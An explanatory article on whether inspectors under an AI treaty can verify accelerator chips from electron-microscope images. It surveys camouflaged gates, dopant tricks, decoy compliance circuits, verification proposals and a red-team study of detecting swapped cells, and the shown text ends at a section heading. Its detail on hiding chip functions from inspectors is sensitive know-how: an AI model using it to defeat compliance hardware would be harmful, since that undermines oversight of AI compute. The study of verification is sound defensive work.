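# Camouflaged gates, dopant changes and decoy wiring: can inspectors trust images of an AI chip?

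## What a chip image shows and what it leaves out

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the metal wiring between them. An analyst can take a chip apart, photograph it layer by layer and work out much of what it does. Companies have long used this kind of reverse engineering to study competitors' products and support patent claims. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (Torrance and James, 2009) points out that United States law protects the practice when its purpose is teaching, analysis or evaluation. Designers who wanted to keep their circuits private responded with camouflage, meaning structures that look like one circuit under a microscope but work as another.

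The same techniques would matter to an AI treaty that relied on examining chips. An inspector would image and test sampled chips to decide whether they do what the inspected state has declared, and that state may control both the design and the factory. Designers invented camouflage to mislead commercial rivals who examine chips under a microscope, and the inspector would be in the same position as those rivals.

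### Transistors, cells and wiring

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. Current passes between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. The transistor's gate sits above the channel, and the voltage on it controls whether the channel conducts. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the technology behind nearly all digital chips, combines two types of transistor: NMOS, which conducts when its gate voltage is high, and PMOS, which conducts when its gate voltage is low.

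One transistor of each type makes an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The PMOS transistor connects the output to the supply voltage, the NMOS transistor connects it to ground, and a single input drives both gates. A low input switches on the PMOS transistor, which pulls the output up to 1, and a high input switches on the NMOS transistor, which pulls it down to 0. A two-input NAND ("not and") needs two such pairs. Its PMOS transistors are in parallel, so either can pull the output up, while its NMOS transistors are in series, so both must conduct to pull it down. The output is therefore 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers call these circuits logic gates, a different sense of "gate" from the gate of a transistor.

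NMOS and PMOS transistors differ in their dopants, the impurities that the manufacturer adds to the silicon. Phosphorus makes silicon n-type, with spare electrons that carry current. Boron makes it p-type, so the gaps left by missing electrons carry the current instead. An NMOS transistor has an n-type source and drain in p-type surroundings, and a PMOS transistor has the reverse. Dopants in the channel also help set the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor switches on.

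Vertical metal plugs called contacts join the transistors to the first wiring layer above them, and plugs called vias join one wiring layer to another. Torrance and James counted up to 12 metal layers in chips of the 45 nm generation ("45 nm" names a manufacturing process and once tracked the size of its smallest features).

Engineers design such a chip with software rather than drawing each transistor. Botero, Wilson and colleagues (2020) outline the usual process in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*. Engineers describe the intended behaviour in a hardware design language, and software converts the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then places the gates on the chip and routes the wires. Most gates are standard cells, ready-made layouts of a few transistors that each perform one small function, and the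 same cell may recur a great many times across a chip. The result is a layout file, usually in the GDSII format, which holds the shapes for every layer and goes to the foundry, the factory that makes the chip. The declared layout in a treaty inspection would be a file of this kind.

### From a packaged chip to a netlist

Image-based analysis follows that route in reverse. *Covert Gates* (Shakya, Shen and colleagues, 2019) divides the work into four steps: opening the package, delayering, imaging and reconstruction.

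Hot or corrosive acid dissolves most chip packages without harming the silicon, though ceramic ones need heat or mechanical force. The next step, delayering, strips the chip one layer at a time with plasma, wet chemicals and polishing, and the surface has to stay flat throughout. Delayering is harder than opening the package because the chip contains so many materials. In a 65 nm Texas Instruments processor for Nokia phones, Torrance and James found seven metal layers between 0.15 and 1.4 micrometres thick, separated by six kinds of insulator. A well-equipped laboratory of the time kept more than a hundred removal recipes. A full analysis destroys several copies of the chip, because the laboratory needs a separate sample exposed at each metal layer and another at the level of the transistor gates.

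Optical microscopes were sufficient for imaging chips down to the 0.25 micrometre generation. From 0.18 micrometres onwards, the smallest features are too small for them to resolve, so analysts use the scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a focused beam of electrons over the surface and records the electrons that come back. Shakya and colleagues put its resolution below 1 nm for certain materials, and it covers large areas faster than other instruments with similar resolution. An automated stage takes thousands of pictures of each layer. Software stitches them together and then aligns the layers so that each via meets the right wire above and below. Laboratories have since used the same method on a 10 nm chip and made out individual vias in its lowest wiring layers, although uneven contrast along some of the wires hampered automatic tracing. Current AI chips are made with even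 finer processes, and it is an inference that the method works on them at full-chip scale.

Analysts reconstruct a netlist from the images. They must first learn what a transistor looks like in that chip, since appearances differ from one manufacturing process to another. *Reverse engineering CMOS, illustrated with a vintage Soviet counter chip* (2024) shows that even in a simple old chip, a contact appears only as a small oval slightly darker than the metal around it, and neighbouring transistors can share a region of silicon with no visible boundary. In large digital chips, the software searches for whole standard cells. Once someone has worked out what a cell does, the program labels every other cell with the same shape.

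This shortcut makes it practical to read a chip with hundreds of millions of gates. It also allows errors, because the program assigns each gate's function by its appearance. Analysts check the result for vias that meet no wire, wires that end nowhere, inputs that nothing drives and outputs shorted together. These checks catch the effects of dust, poor images and faulty recognition. A camouflaged cell can pass all of them, because its layout is valid even though it suggests the wrong function.

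### What the image does not settle

Most of the contrast in an SEM image comes from surface relief and from differences between materials, such as metal and glass. Dopants contribute much less. Silicon has about 5 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, and Shakya and colleagues doped the sources and drains of their test transistors to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ atoms per cubic centimetre, or one foreign atom in every 50 to 500. A detector that responds to chemical composition still registers such a region as silicon.

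Dopants alter the electrical potential at the surface, and different parts of a circuit drain away the beam's charge at different rates. Both effects change the brightness of an SEM image, and analysts use them in a technique called passive voltage contrast. But the signal is faint and blurred. Shakya and colleagues cite an experiment that claimed to detect doped features only 1 nm wide, but these features measured more than 20 nm across in the final image, so two doped regions closer together than that would merge.

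An ordinary chip image shows geometry and some material contrast. The circuit's function also depends on the dopants, the threshold voltages and whether each contact conducts.

For example, the NAND described earlier has two inputs, A and B. If the PMOS transistor on B never conducts and the NMOS transistor on B always does, then B has no effect and the cell inverts A. Every transistor, contact and wire can still be where a NAND needs it.

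| Input A | Input B | Output of a true NAND | Output with B disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs differ in one of the four rows, so an electrical test of this cell would miss the change unless it set A to 1 and B to 0.

Shakya and colleagues group camouflage techniques by whether they rely on dummy contacts, threshold voltage, doping or wiring. For an inspector, it is more useful to group them by which property the image doesn't reveal, and to include ordinary cells that happen to look alike.

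| Property the image leaves open | How concealment exploits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type and amount of dopant | A normal-looking transistor stays permanently on or off | One cell layout that serves as an inverter, a buffer (which passes its input on unchanged) or a constant 0 or 1 |
| Threshold voltage | Transistors of identical shape respond differently to the same gate voltage | One structure that works as AND or as OR |
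| Whether a contact or via conducts | A thin insulating film interrupts a plug that looks complete | One cell that works as NAND, NOR or XOR |
| Which wires carry signals | Decoy connections run beside real ones | Magnesium wires that oxidise when exposed and then resemble dummy wires of magnesium oxide |
| Detail outside the imaged layers or too fine to resolve | Standard cells with different functions give the same picture | Look-alike cells within an ordinary library |

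These categories overlap. Dopant changes often work by shifting a threshold voltage, and the covert gates of Shakya and colleagues combine altered dopants with false contacts. These gates look like ordinary cells but have an input with no effect. The evidence is uneven. Shakya and colleagues made and photographed test structures, but they found no published images of the magnesium wires and doubted that such wires could be manufactured reliably.

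Some instruments can detect dopant changes described as "invisible". Chemical stains have revealed doped regions for decades, though Torrance and James call staining "more of an art than a science". They preferred scanning capacitance microscopy, which maps positive and negative doping directly, and they applied it to cross-sections. A cross-section covers only a sliver of a chip. Coverage is often the difficulty for an inspector, because a method that can determine one transistor's doping may be far too slow for billions.

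The research literature also assumes more trust than a treaty inspector would have. Shakya and colleagues assume that the designer and foundry are honest and that the only adversary is a hostile buyer. Botero and colleagues take the defender's side and recommend comparing SEM images with a "golden" layout from a trusted designer, which they argue lets a chip's owner cope even with dummy contacts. But an inspector's reference layout would come from the party under inspection.

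### Where the techniques came from

The Z80, a microprocessor that Zilog announced in 1976, is a well-documented early case. It used only NMOS transistors. In such circuits, a depletion transistor usually pulls the output up. It differs from the other transistors only by an extra dose of dopant, which lowers its threshold voltage below zero so that it conducts even with no voltage on its gate. Hobbyists who reconstructed the 6502, another processor of the period, report in *NMOS Depletion Mode Transistors* that this dose does not show in their photographs. They had to infer from the surrounding circuit which transistors had received it.

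Zilog exploited this gap, according to its co-founder Federico Faggin in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Federico Faggin* (2006). Faggin and the designer Masatoshi Shima placed about nine "traps" across the chip, using depletion transistors where a copier would expect normal ones. The first trap cut off communication with the chip's internal bus, so that a copy would appear dead, and the later ones were progressively subtler. The last came from a logic error Shima had found, which made a conditional jump fail after certain earlier instructions. Zilog corrected the error by changing the dopants in a few transistors without altering the visible circuit, so anyone who copied the visible circuit also copied the error.

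Faggin recalled that the Japanese company NEC fell into the traps, and that an engineer who had led a copying project at National Semiconductor complained of losing nine months to them. Physical evidence supports the core of the story. Skorobogatov (2014), in *Searching traps in Zilog Z80 CPU*, stripped a Z80 down to the silicon and applied an etch that acts differently on doped regions. Of five suspected trap transistors, four looked like depletion transistors and one looked normal. The total of nine traps and the length of the delays rest on Faggin's memory.

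Patents of the era describe microscopes as a known threat. *Transistor integrated device, particularly usable for coding purposes* warns that simple microscopic observation can reveal a circuit's function, and cites bank cards as a case where this matters. Pechar's *Circuit to prevent pirating of an MOS circuit*, filed in 1983, adds a pseudo-transistor that a copier would mistake for a normal one because of its place in the circuit. Other patents alter the connections. Some place a layer of silicon dioxide under a contact, which hides it, so the metal only appears to reach a transistor. *Covert transformation of transistor properties as a circuit protection method* (Chow, Clark and Baukus, 2005), developed for HRL Laboratories, returned to dopants and used a region of the opposite type to keep a transistor permanently off.

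Two of those inventors, Chow and Baukus, also worked at SypherMedia International, the Californian firm that NYU Abu Dhabi's *IC Camouflaging* credits with developing the technology. *Hardening Logic Encryption against Key Extraction Attacks with Circuit Camouflage*, by Wang, Chow and colleagues, describes two versions of the company's approach. The first mixes a few deceptive cells, which closely imitate a foundry's standard library, into a chip otherwise built from that library. The second builds all or much of a circuit from cells that look nearly the same. The paper lists seven other functions that a cell that looks like a two-input NAND might perform, and eleven for one that looks like an XOR. A small example circuit has about 59 million possible combinations of functions. The company estimates that effective camouflage adds only 1 to 5 per cent more circuitry.

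The security company Inside Secure bought SypherMedia in November 2017 for up to $10 million, according to Advanced Television's *Inside Secure acquires SypherMedia* (2017). At the time, 45 US patents covered SypherMedia's camouflage technology, which protected chips in pay television and printer ink cartridges, according to Design & Reuse's *Inside Secure acquires SypherMedia to boost its Silicon IP business*. Such chips are far smaller and simpler than an AI accelerator, so the technology's commercial success is only indirect evidence about what a state could hide in an accelerator.

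Camouflaged gates are still on sale. Secure-IC advertises *Camogates IP*, a product with look-alike cells for security chips in consumables, and says it builds the cells from a standard cell library and can transfer them to any foundry's design kit. If this is accurate, an inspector could not rule out camouflage just by showing that a chip came from an ordinary production line.

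## Stating the claim that the images must support

How much a camouflaged gate matters depends on what the inspected state has declared. One disguised gate cannot turn a network switch into a chip for training AI, but it might be enough to disable a licence check. An inspector therefore has to decide which claim to check before choosing what to image. An AI treaty could involve at least four such claims.

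| Declared claim | Image evidence that would support it | Least that a false claim must misrepresent |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is not an AI accelerator | No large arrays of multiplication circuits, and no memory connections wide enough to feed them | A large, repetitive part of the chip |
| The chip matches an approved design | Every layer agrees with the declared layout, and the layout yields the approved netlist | One cell |
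| The chip contains a working compliance circuit | The circuit is present, its cells work as they appear to, and it connects to the functions it should control | A few gates, possibly one |
| The chip contains nothing undeclared | Every structure has a declared purpose | One structure of any size |

### From a whole processor to a single gate

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that neural networks require. Notes to a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe current accelerators as easy to tell from other chips because they have specialised matrix-multiplication circuits and a large capacity of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that sits beside the processor. They also have many arithmetic circuits. Nvidia's H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Shavit's *What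 does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). At an assumed clock rate of 2 GHz, that is 500,000 operations per cycle, which requires 250,000 circuits that each perform one multiplication and one addition per cycle. A state that denied having such a chip would need to disguise the whole array of circuits and the wiring that feeds it.

The notes describe chips whose makers are not hiding anything, and they acknowledge that designs will change. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that a chip's function is hard to tell from its outward characteristics, and their draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex. An inspector cannot test the claim without that definition. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, borrow a definition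 from US export controls, based on total performance, performance density or whether the chip is marketed for data centres. Images can help assess the first two. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose scanning a chip to work out how many operations it can perform per clock cycle, then measuring the clock speed separately, for instance from electromagnetic emissions. This would measure the chip's capacity without revealing its purpose. Shavit points out that the same chips also run climate models.

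Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose two comparisons to show that a chip matches an approved design. The inspector checks that the manufactured layout is exactly the declared one, and then that the declared layout corresponds to the declared netlist "with no analog additions". Such additions would act through voltage or stored charge and so would not appear in the netlist as ordinary gates. Camouflage weakens the first comparison because a matching image confirms a cell's geometry but not its function. The inspector could also rerun the software that turned the design into a layout, but its output can vary from run to run, and processing a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Neither method shows that the approved design is harmless. Its author is also a suspect, so someone has to review the design separately for backdoors.

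Compliance circuits are small compared with a whole accelerator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four functions for them: reporting on training and other AI workloads, verifying or limiting how many accelerators are connected, reporting a chip's location, and refusing to run without a licence. Finding the circuit in an image is not enough, because Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that a root of trust, the component that vouches for the rest of the system, could be a decoy with no functional connection to the chip around it. They also raise concerns about the firmware that starts the chip, which manufacturers often burn into permanent memory. Malicious firmware could give a false report about itself, so the inspector may have to image the memory that holds it.

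Because a compliance circuit is small, a false claim about it needs to misrepresent only a few gates, but the inspector also knows roughly where to look. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest scanning only a known security module when time is short, and techniques that are far too slow for billions of transistors become realistic for a block this small. The inspector must also follow the connections out of the block, because a correctly built circuit may not be connected to the rest of the chip.

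The claim that a chip contains nothing undeclared is the hardest to support. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that proving a negative often requires an exhaustive search for ways it could be false. On a chip, that means accounting for every structure in every layer, including those that resemble declared ones. A hardware Trojan, which is a change deliberately hidden in a chip to alter what it does, may be very small. An inspector would do better to test narrower claims, such as that the chip has no undeclared multiplication arrays, or that nothing undeclared connects to the compliance circuit.

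### What treaty proposals ask of chip inspections

The proposals from 2023 focus on what happens to a chip after it leaves the factory. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector confirms the serial number, reads the chip's activity logs and checks that nobody has tampered with the logging mechanism. Shavit expects this to work because most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. Camouflage leaves no such damage, since the factory builds it in. Shavit mentions in a footnote that a chipmaker might collude with the inspected party, but the example is firmware that disables logging, not altered circuits.

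Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers a hypothetical treaty in which one of the two main violations is possessing many advanced AI chips that "lack required design features". Baker counts a chip as sound only if its maker designed it appropriately and nobody has tampered with it since. The proposed countermeasures mostly address tampering. Inspectors would examine random samples of chips at data centres and storage sites, including soon after production, and cameras would be used to detect interference. Baker does not explain how an inspector would recognise that a feature was missing from the start. In a footnote, Baker suggests examining the chip-making machines, but warns that this could be harder, more disruptive and more sensitive. Baker expects the inspections, combined with checks for hidden chips, to detect at least 90 per cent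 of violations. That estimate depends on hardware verification methods that the study lists as still needing development.

In a proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with risks from advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart would have international inspectors evaluate chip designs for backdoors and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips implement the intended design. A small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security, might repeat these tests throughout development. The proposal does not specify how the experts would confirm the match. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would have inspectors at the factory check a sample of chips for the required mechanisms, possibly midway through production. Inspecting midway could help inspectors detect camouflage, because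 the transistors are easier to reach before the wiring covers them, though this is an inference. Wasil and colleagues list only one way to evade factory inspections, which is to conceal manufacturing capacity.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues give the most detailed account of the laboratory work. They propose delayering a random sample of chips, scanning each layer and extracting the circuit, possibly alongside oversight of manufacturing. They mark all of these steps as technically ambitious. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. To save time, a laboratory could scan several copies of a chip at once, each exposed at a different layer, or use several electron beams on one layer, but both options require more equipment.

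#### How many chips to examine

Baker's 2023 study includes a formula for the size of a random sample. If M of a state's N chips are non-compliant, an inspector who wants to find at least one of them with probability p must examine about

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

chips in each round of inspections. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, this gives 22 chips if one in ten is non-compliant, 230 if one in a hundred is, and about 23,000 if one in ten thousand is. If every chip has the same alteration, any single chip will contain it.

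Factories print each layer through a mask, a kind of stencil, and all chips from the same set of masks share the same pattern. A few randomly selected chips are therefore enough to check for a change to the design. A larger sample is needed if the state has altered only a small fraction of its stock. Shavit estimates that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would occupy about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips. Reading serial numbers and logs at that rate is plausible, but delayering is not, because each full analysis uses up several chips.

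The formula also assumes that an inspector recognises every non-compliant chip in the sample. That assumption fails for camouflage. If an alteration doesn't show in a given kind of image of one chip, it won't show in the same kind of image of the next, so the inspector needs a different measurement rather than a larger sample.

#### The case against inspecting finished chips

Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify a finished chip made with a leading process. They know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip, so a state could not use any chip it had inspected this way. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so dozens of clean samples would not guarantee that the rest were clean. They conclude that advanced chips are difficult to verify unless the parties build them cooperatively, and they expect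 chip companies and their home governments to resist such cooperation to protect trade secrets.

Harack and colleagues disagree with Baker, Kulp and colleagues partly about which violation matters. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspections can constrain a state that has to modify many chips, but they are concerned that one modified chip inside a secure group could give an outsider access to the group's data. No practical sample would reliably catch that chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are concerned with AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Disguising accelerators or disabling compliance circuits on that scale leaves many altered chips to find.

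Harack and colleagues are also unsure whether destructive imaging could recover a complete modern design. Their example of a chip that inspectors can image reliably is much older and simpler. Published work on a 10 nm chip suggests that the limit of imaging is well beyond that example, but doesn't show how far beyond.

None of these proposals discusses camouflaged gates in its account of chip inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues come closest, warning about decoy components and analog additions. Scher and Thiergart mention backdoors in designs, and Harack and colleagues mention hidden hardware circumventions, but neither considers a gate whose image matches the declaration and whose function does not. The proposals leave the inspector to establish what a chip does but do not address structures made to mislead the inspector.

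### What changes when the designer is the suspect

Research on camouflage and hardware Trojans usually assumes an honest designer, though Trojan researchers often suspect the factory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider a harder situation, in which a government coordinates the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user against the inspector. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said they usually study different threats.

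| | Camouflage research | Much hardware Trojan research | Treaty inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Trusted | Trusted | Suspect |
| Factory | Trusted | Suspect | Suspect |
| Who examines the chip | A rival who bought it | Its owner or designer | An inspector with agreed rights |
| Reference layout | None | From a trusted designer | From the inspected state |
| Question | What does this circuit do? | Did the factory change the design? | Is the declaration true? |

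Physical findings hold regardless of who built a chip or why. This applies both when two gates with different functions look the same in an SEM and when an etch or an electrical measurement tells them apart. But each finding comes from a particular manufacturing process and instrument, so applying it to current AI chips is an inference.

Estimates of how long camouflage would delay a rival apply less readily to inspection. The millions of possible combinations in the example from Wang, Chow and colleagues are a serious obstacle for someone who doesn't know what the circuit is for. An inspector already has a declared function for every gate and only has to check whether the chip departs from it. One proven mismatch would refute the claim that the chip matches its declared design, but confirming the claim takes much more work because it means checking every cell the claim depends on.

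Commercial limits on camouflage are a poor guide to what a state could do. A company wants cells that add little circuitry and that an ordinary foundry can make. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification, and they caution against assuming that a state could not change what a company chose to save money. An inspector should therefore still consider techniques that researchers judged too expensive. There is more reason to rule out a technique that they found did not work physically, though a state with its own factory might eventually overcome the problem.

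Even a layout from an untrusted state can expose a contradiction, because the state must explain every difference between the layout it declared and the chip. A commercial designer has no obligation to explain such differences to a rival.

The inspector may also have access that a rival lacks. Under suitable rules, the state would have to hand over layouts, records of each manufacturing step, several dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and working chips. With several dies, a laboratory can stain one for dopants and use another for passive voltage contrast, rather than having to choose one destructive test. The inspector can use a working chip to compare a suspicious block's electrical behaviour with its declared function. The process records come from the suspect and may be false, but they specify which regions received which dopants, and the laboratory can check this on the silicon.

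States may refuse to give this much access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think the loss of trade secrets may be smaller than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. An ambiguous gate is weaker evidence of a violation than a refusal is, because honest companies also use camouflage to protect their products. The inspector can ask the state to declare what the gate does and then test that answer.

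## Comparing images with the declared layout, cell by cell

The declared layout assigns a standard cell to every position on the chip, so an inspector can check whether each cell looks like its declared type. In a public test of this approach, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, compared four real chips with layouts that a team member had altered, and found 37 of the 40 changes. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images. They found ordinary cells that perform opposite functions yet look the same, and concluded that better microscopes alone would not solve the problem.

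### From the back of the chip to a single cell

Delayering from the top must remove every metal layer to reach the transistors, so Puschner and colleagues worked from the back. They milled away most of the silicon beneath the circuit, dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide and photographed the exposed underside with an SEM. This gave them a picture of every cell without removing any metal layers. But the picture doesn't show the wiring above, so inspectors can't use it to confirm that the cells are connected as declared.

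The bright round spots in these pictures are the ends of metal plugs. The grey areas are shallow trench isolation, the insulator-filled trenches that separate neighbouring transistors, and the dark background is silicon. Both research teams call the plugs vias, though plugs at this level are strictly called contacts.

After the images are stitched together as usual, a program reads the outline of every cell from the GDSII file, mirrors the outlines because the chip was imaged from below, and fits them to the stitched image. Small stitching errors had distorted the image into a slight trapezoid, which shifting, scaling and rotating the outlines could not correct, so the team used a perspective transformation. Some steps are still manual. According to the instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software the team released, the operator looks at about every fifth picture, notes how far the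 outlines are off, and adjusts the brightness thresholds before starting the automatic run.

The program then cuts out the picture of each cell and tests it. Filler cells only fill gaps and contain essentially nothing, so the program searches them for bright round spots. If it finds enough, a working cell probably occupies a space declared empty. For working cells, the program uses template matching, which measures how closely each picture correlates with a reference picture of the declared type. It flags the cell if the match is poor. Some types look too similar for this to work, so the team added a version that extracts the contacts and compares only their pattern.

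#### Where the reference picture comes from

Puschner and colleagues took their reference pictures from the chip under test, using the first cell of each type that their program came across. That works if only a few cells have been altered, because an altered cell differs from the others of its type. But if a state had built every cell of one type differently from what it declared, the cells would all match and the program would flag none of them. This is an inference, because the experiment did not include such a case.

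An inspector could close this gap by taking the reference from the declared layout, provided the state hands over the complete file with the position of every contact. Dorschel and colleagues note that their comparison method works with contact positions from any source, including the factory's cell library. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes building a set of reference cells into unused space on the chip, testing them electrically to establish what each one does, and then imaging them. The proposal assumes an honest designer, so an inspector would also need to check that the test circuit reports the results accurately.

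### Forty changes in four chips

Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed four chips during doctoral work and had them manufactured in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. The team could not alter finished silicon, so Moos altered the layout files instead. The other researchers received the genuine chips and the altered layouts, and did not know where the changes were.

In a treaty inspection, the chip would be the false one, and the layout would describe what the inspector expects. The program only checks whether the two disagree, so the reversal matters little for detecting a swapped cell. But the reversal does mean that nobody built a working hardware Trojan. Moos placed the changes at random, and they served no purpose. A real Trojan might also need changes to the wiring, which would give the inspector something else to find.

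An early slide in the team's presentation lists six added and four replaced cells per chip, but the results slide lists four added and six replaced. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022), the record published with the data, supports the results slide, with four exchanged filler cells and six exchanged working cells in each layout. An "added" cell is therefore a working cell on the chip in a place where the altered layout shows filler.

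| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, including filler | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
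| SEM imaging (hours, approximate) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Detection software (hours, approximate) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The four chips contained 3,410,580 cells in total and produced 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) gives about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, a total that probably excludes filler cells. Debris or dust affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. An inspector with a second copy of the chip could clear many of these alarms, because dust is unlikely to land in the same place twice, while an alteration in the masks appears on every copy.

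The added cells were easy to find because contacts stand out against an empty background. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Each chip had only six replacements, so the detection rates for them are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 54 to 100 per cent for six found out of six, and 12 to 88 per cent for three out of six.

The experiment also did not show why some changes were missed. The 28 nm images were noisier than the others, but the 28 nm cells might also have been more alike. In 2023 the researchers hoped to find the missed changes by using microscopes designed for chips, a clean room and machine learning. These would help if noise was the cause, but not if the cells were indistinguishable under the microscope.

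### Measuring how alike two cells look

Dorschel and colleagues separated the two explanations by removing most of the noise before comparing cells. For each cell type, they took 50 examples from the images and recorded only the positions of the contacts. They then aligned the examples and kept each contact that appeared in a majority of them. This removed bright specks that appeared in only one picture but kept real contacts that were faint in a few. The researchers checked each averaged pattern by hand, and fewer than 10 per cent needed correction.

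Finding the contacts was harder at 28 nm, where a fixed brightness threshold no longer worked. The team instead lowered the threshold gradually. As it falls, bright spots appear and merge, and the program keeps the spots that last longest before merging. This method can find a contact even in a dim part of the picture, because the contact only has to be brighter than its surroundings.

The similarity of two averaged patterns, A and B, is the share of their contacts that line up:

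S(A, B) = matched contacts / (matched contacts + unmatched contacts)

Two contacts match if they lie within half of the process's minimum feature spacing, and each matching pair counts once. A score of 1 means that the patterns are the same, and 0 means that none of the contacts match. In the researchers' example, one version of a two-input OR gate has 13 contacts and another has 15. Twelve of them match. One contact in each version is out of place, and the second version has two extra contacts, so four remain unmatched and the score is 12/16, or 0.75.

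The team calculated this score for every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, because a cell of a different width would not fit into the same space and swapping two cells with the same function would not change the logic. Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was 0.35 at 90 nm, 0.373 at 65 nm and 0.37 at 40 nm, but 0.5 at 28 nm.

#### The look-alike pairs

Three of the four libraries contained at least one pair with a score of 1. The table below combines the researchers' list of pairs with the number of times each cell type occurs on the chip.

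| Process | Pairs scoring 1.00 | Functions | Cells of these types on the chip | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR | 8,298 | 1.8% |
| 65 nm | 0 (highest score 0.97) | – | 0 | 0% |
| 40 nm | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 | 31 | 0.003% |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four inverter–buffer pairs, one XOR–XNOR pair | 9,631 | 0.7% |

In each of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR outputs 1 when they are the same. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions". Opposite functions often need similar circuits (a buffer is usually two inverters in a row), so their similar contact patterns are less surprising.

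The next five pairs at 28 nm all scored 0.99. The tenth pair differed by a single contact. The 65 nm library had no perfect match, but its near matches were more varied and included buffers that resembled NAND and NOR gates. One type of buffer, used 13,235 times on the chip, scored 0.91 against four different cell types.

These cells come from ordinary libraries and nobody designed them to deceive, so finding one on a chip is not evidence of cheating. But inspectors cannot tell from the image which of two functions the cell performs.

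A score of 1 means only that the contacts match. The two 40 nm cells also look identical in the full SEM images. Some of the other perfect matches differ slightly in structure, but Dorschel and colleagues could not say whether these differences would help an analyst identify a single cell in a noisy image.

### Finding swapped cells with the new score

The original program asked whether a cell looked sufficiently like its declared type. Dorschel and colleagues ask instead whether some other type fits clearly better. They calculate a margin for each cell:

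Δ = S(cell, declared type) − S(cell, best-fitting other type)

A clearly negative margin raises an alarm. Suppose that the layout declares the OR gate with 13 contacts but the chip contains the one with 15. In a perfect image, the cell scores 0.75 against its declared type and 1 against its true type, so Δ is −0.25. Now suppose that a speck of dust adds a false contact. The scores fall to 12/17 and 15/16, or about 0.71 and 0.94, and Δ is still −0.23. Noise lowers both scores by a similar amount and leaves the difference between them nearly intact. (Swapping these two gates would be harmless, as both compute OR.)

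The researchers then repeated the search for the six replaced cells on each chip. The new method found all 24, including the three the original program had missed.

| | False alarms, original method | False alarms, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 343 | 91 |

Dorschel and colleagues write that their method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two. The failure at 65 nm came from bright blemishes that the software misidentified as contacts. Template matching worked better there because it also uses the shape of the isolation trenches, which stood out in those images. The two methods tend to fail for different reasons, so the researchers recommend using them together.

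Moos had placed the 24 replacements at random, so finding them all is weak evidence that the method would catch a state that chooses its changes carefully. To test harder cases, Dorschel and colleagues took the ten most similar pairs of cell types in each library and compared every cell of those types with its partner's pattern, as if someone had swapped them all. At 90 nm the new method missed almost no swaps, except in the pair with a similarity score of 1. At 65 nm it missed about a fifth or fewer in eight of the ten pairs and about half in the other two. At 28 nm it missed most swaps in the five pairs with a score of 1 and did much better on the other five. The older contact-pattern method failed on all ten pairs at 28 nm.

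#### What the error rates would mean for a larger chip

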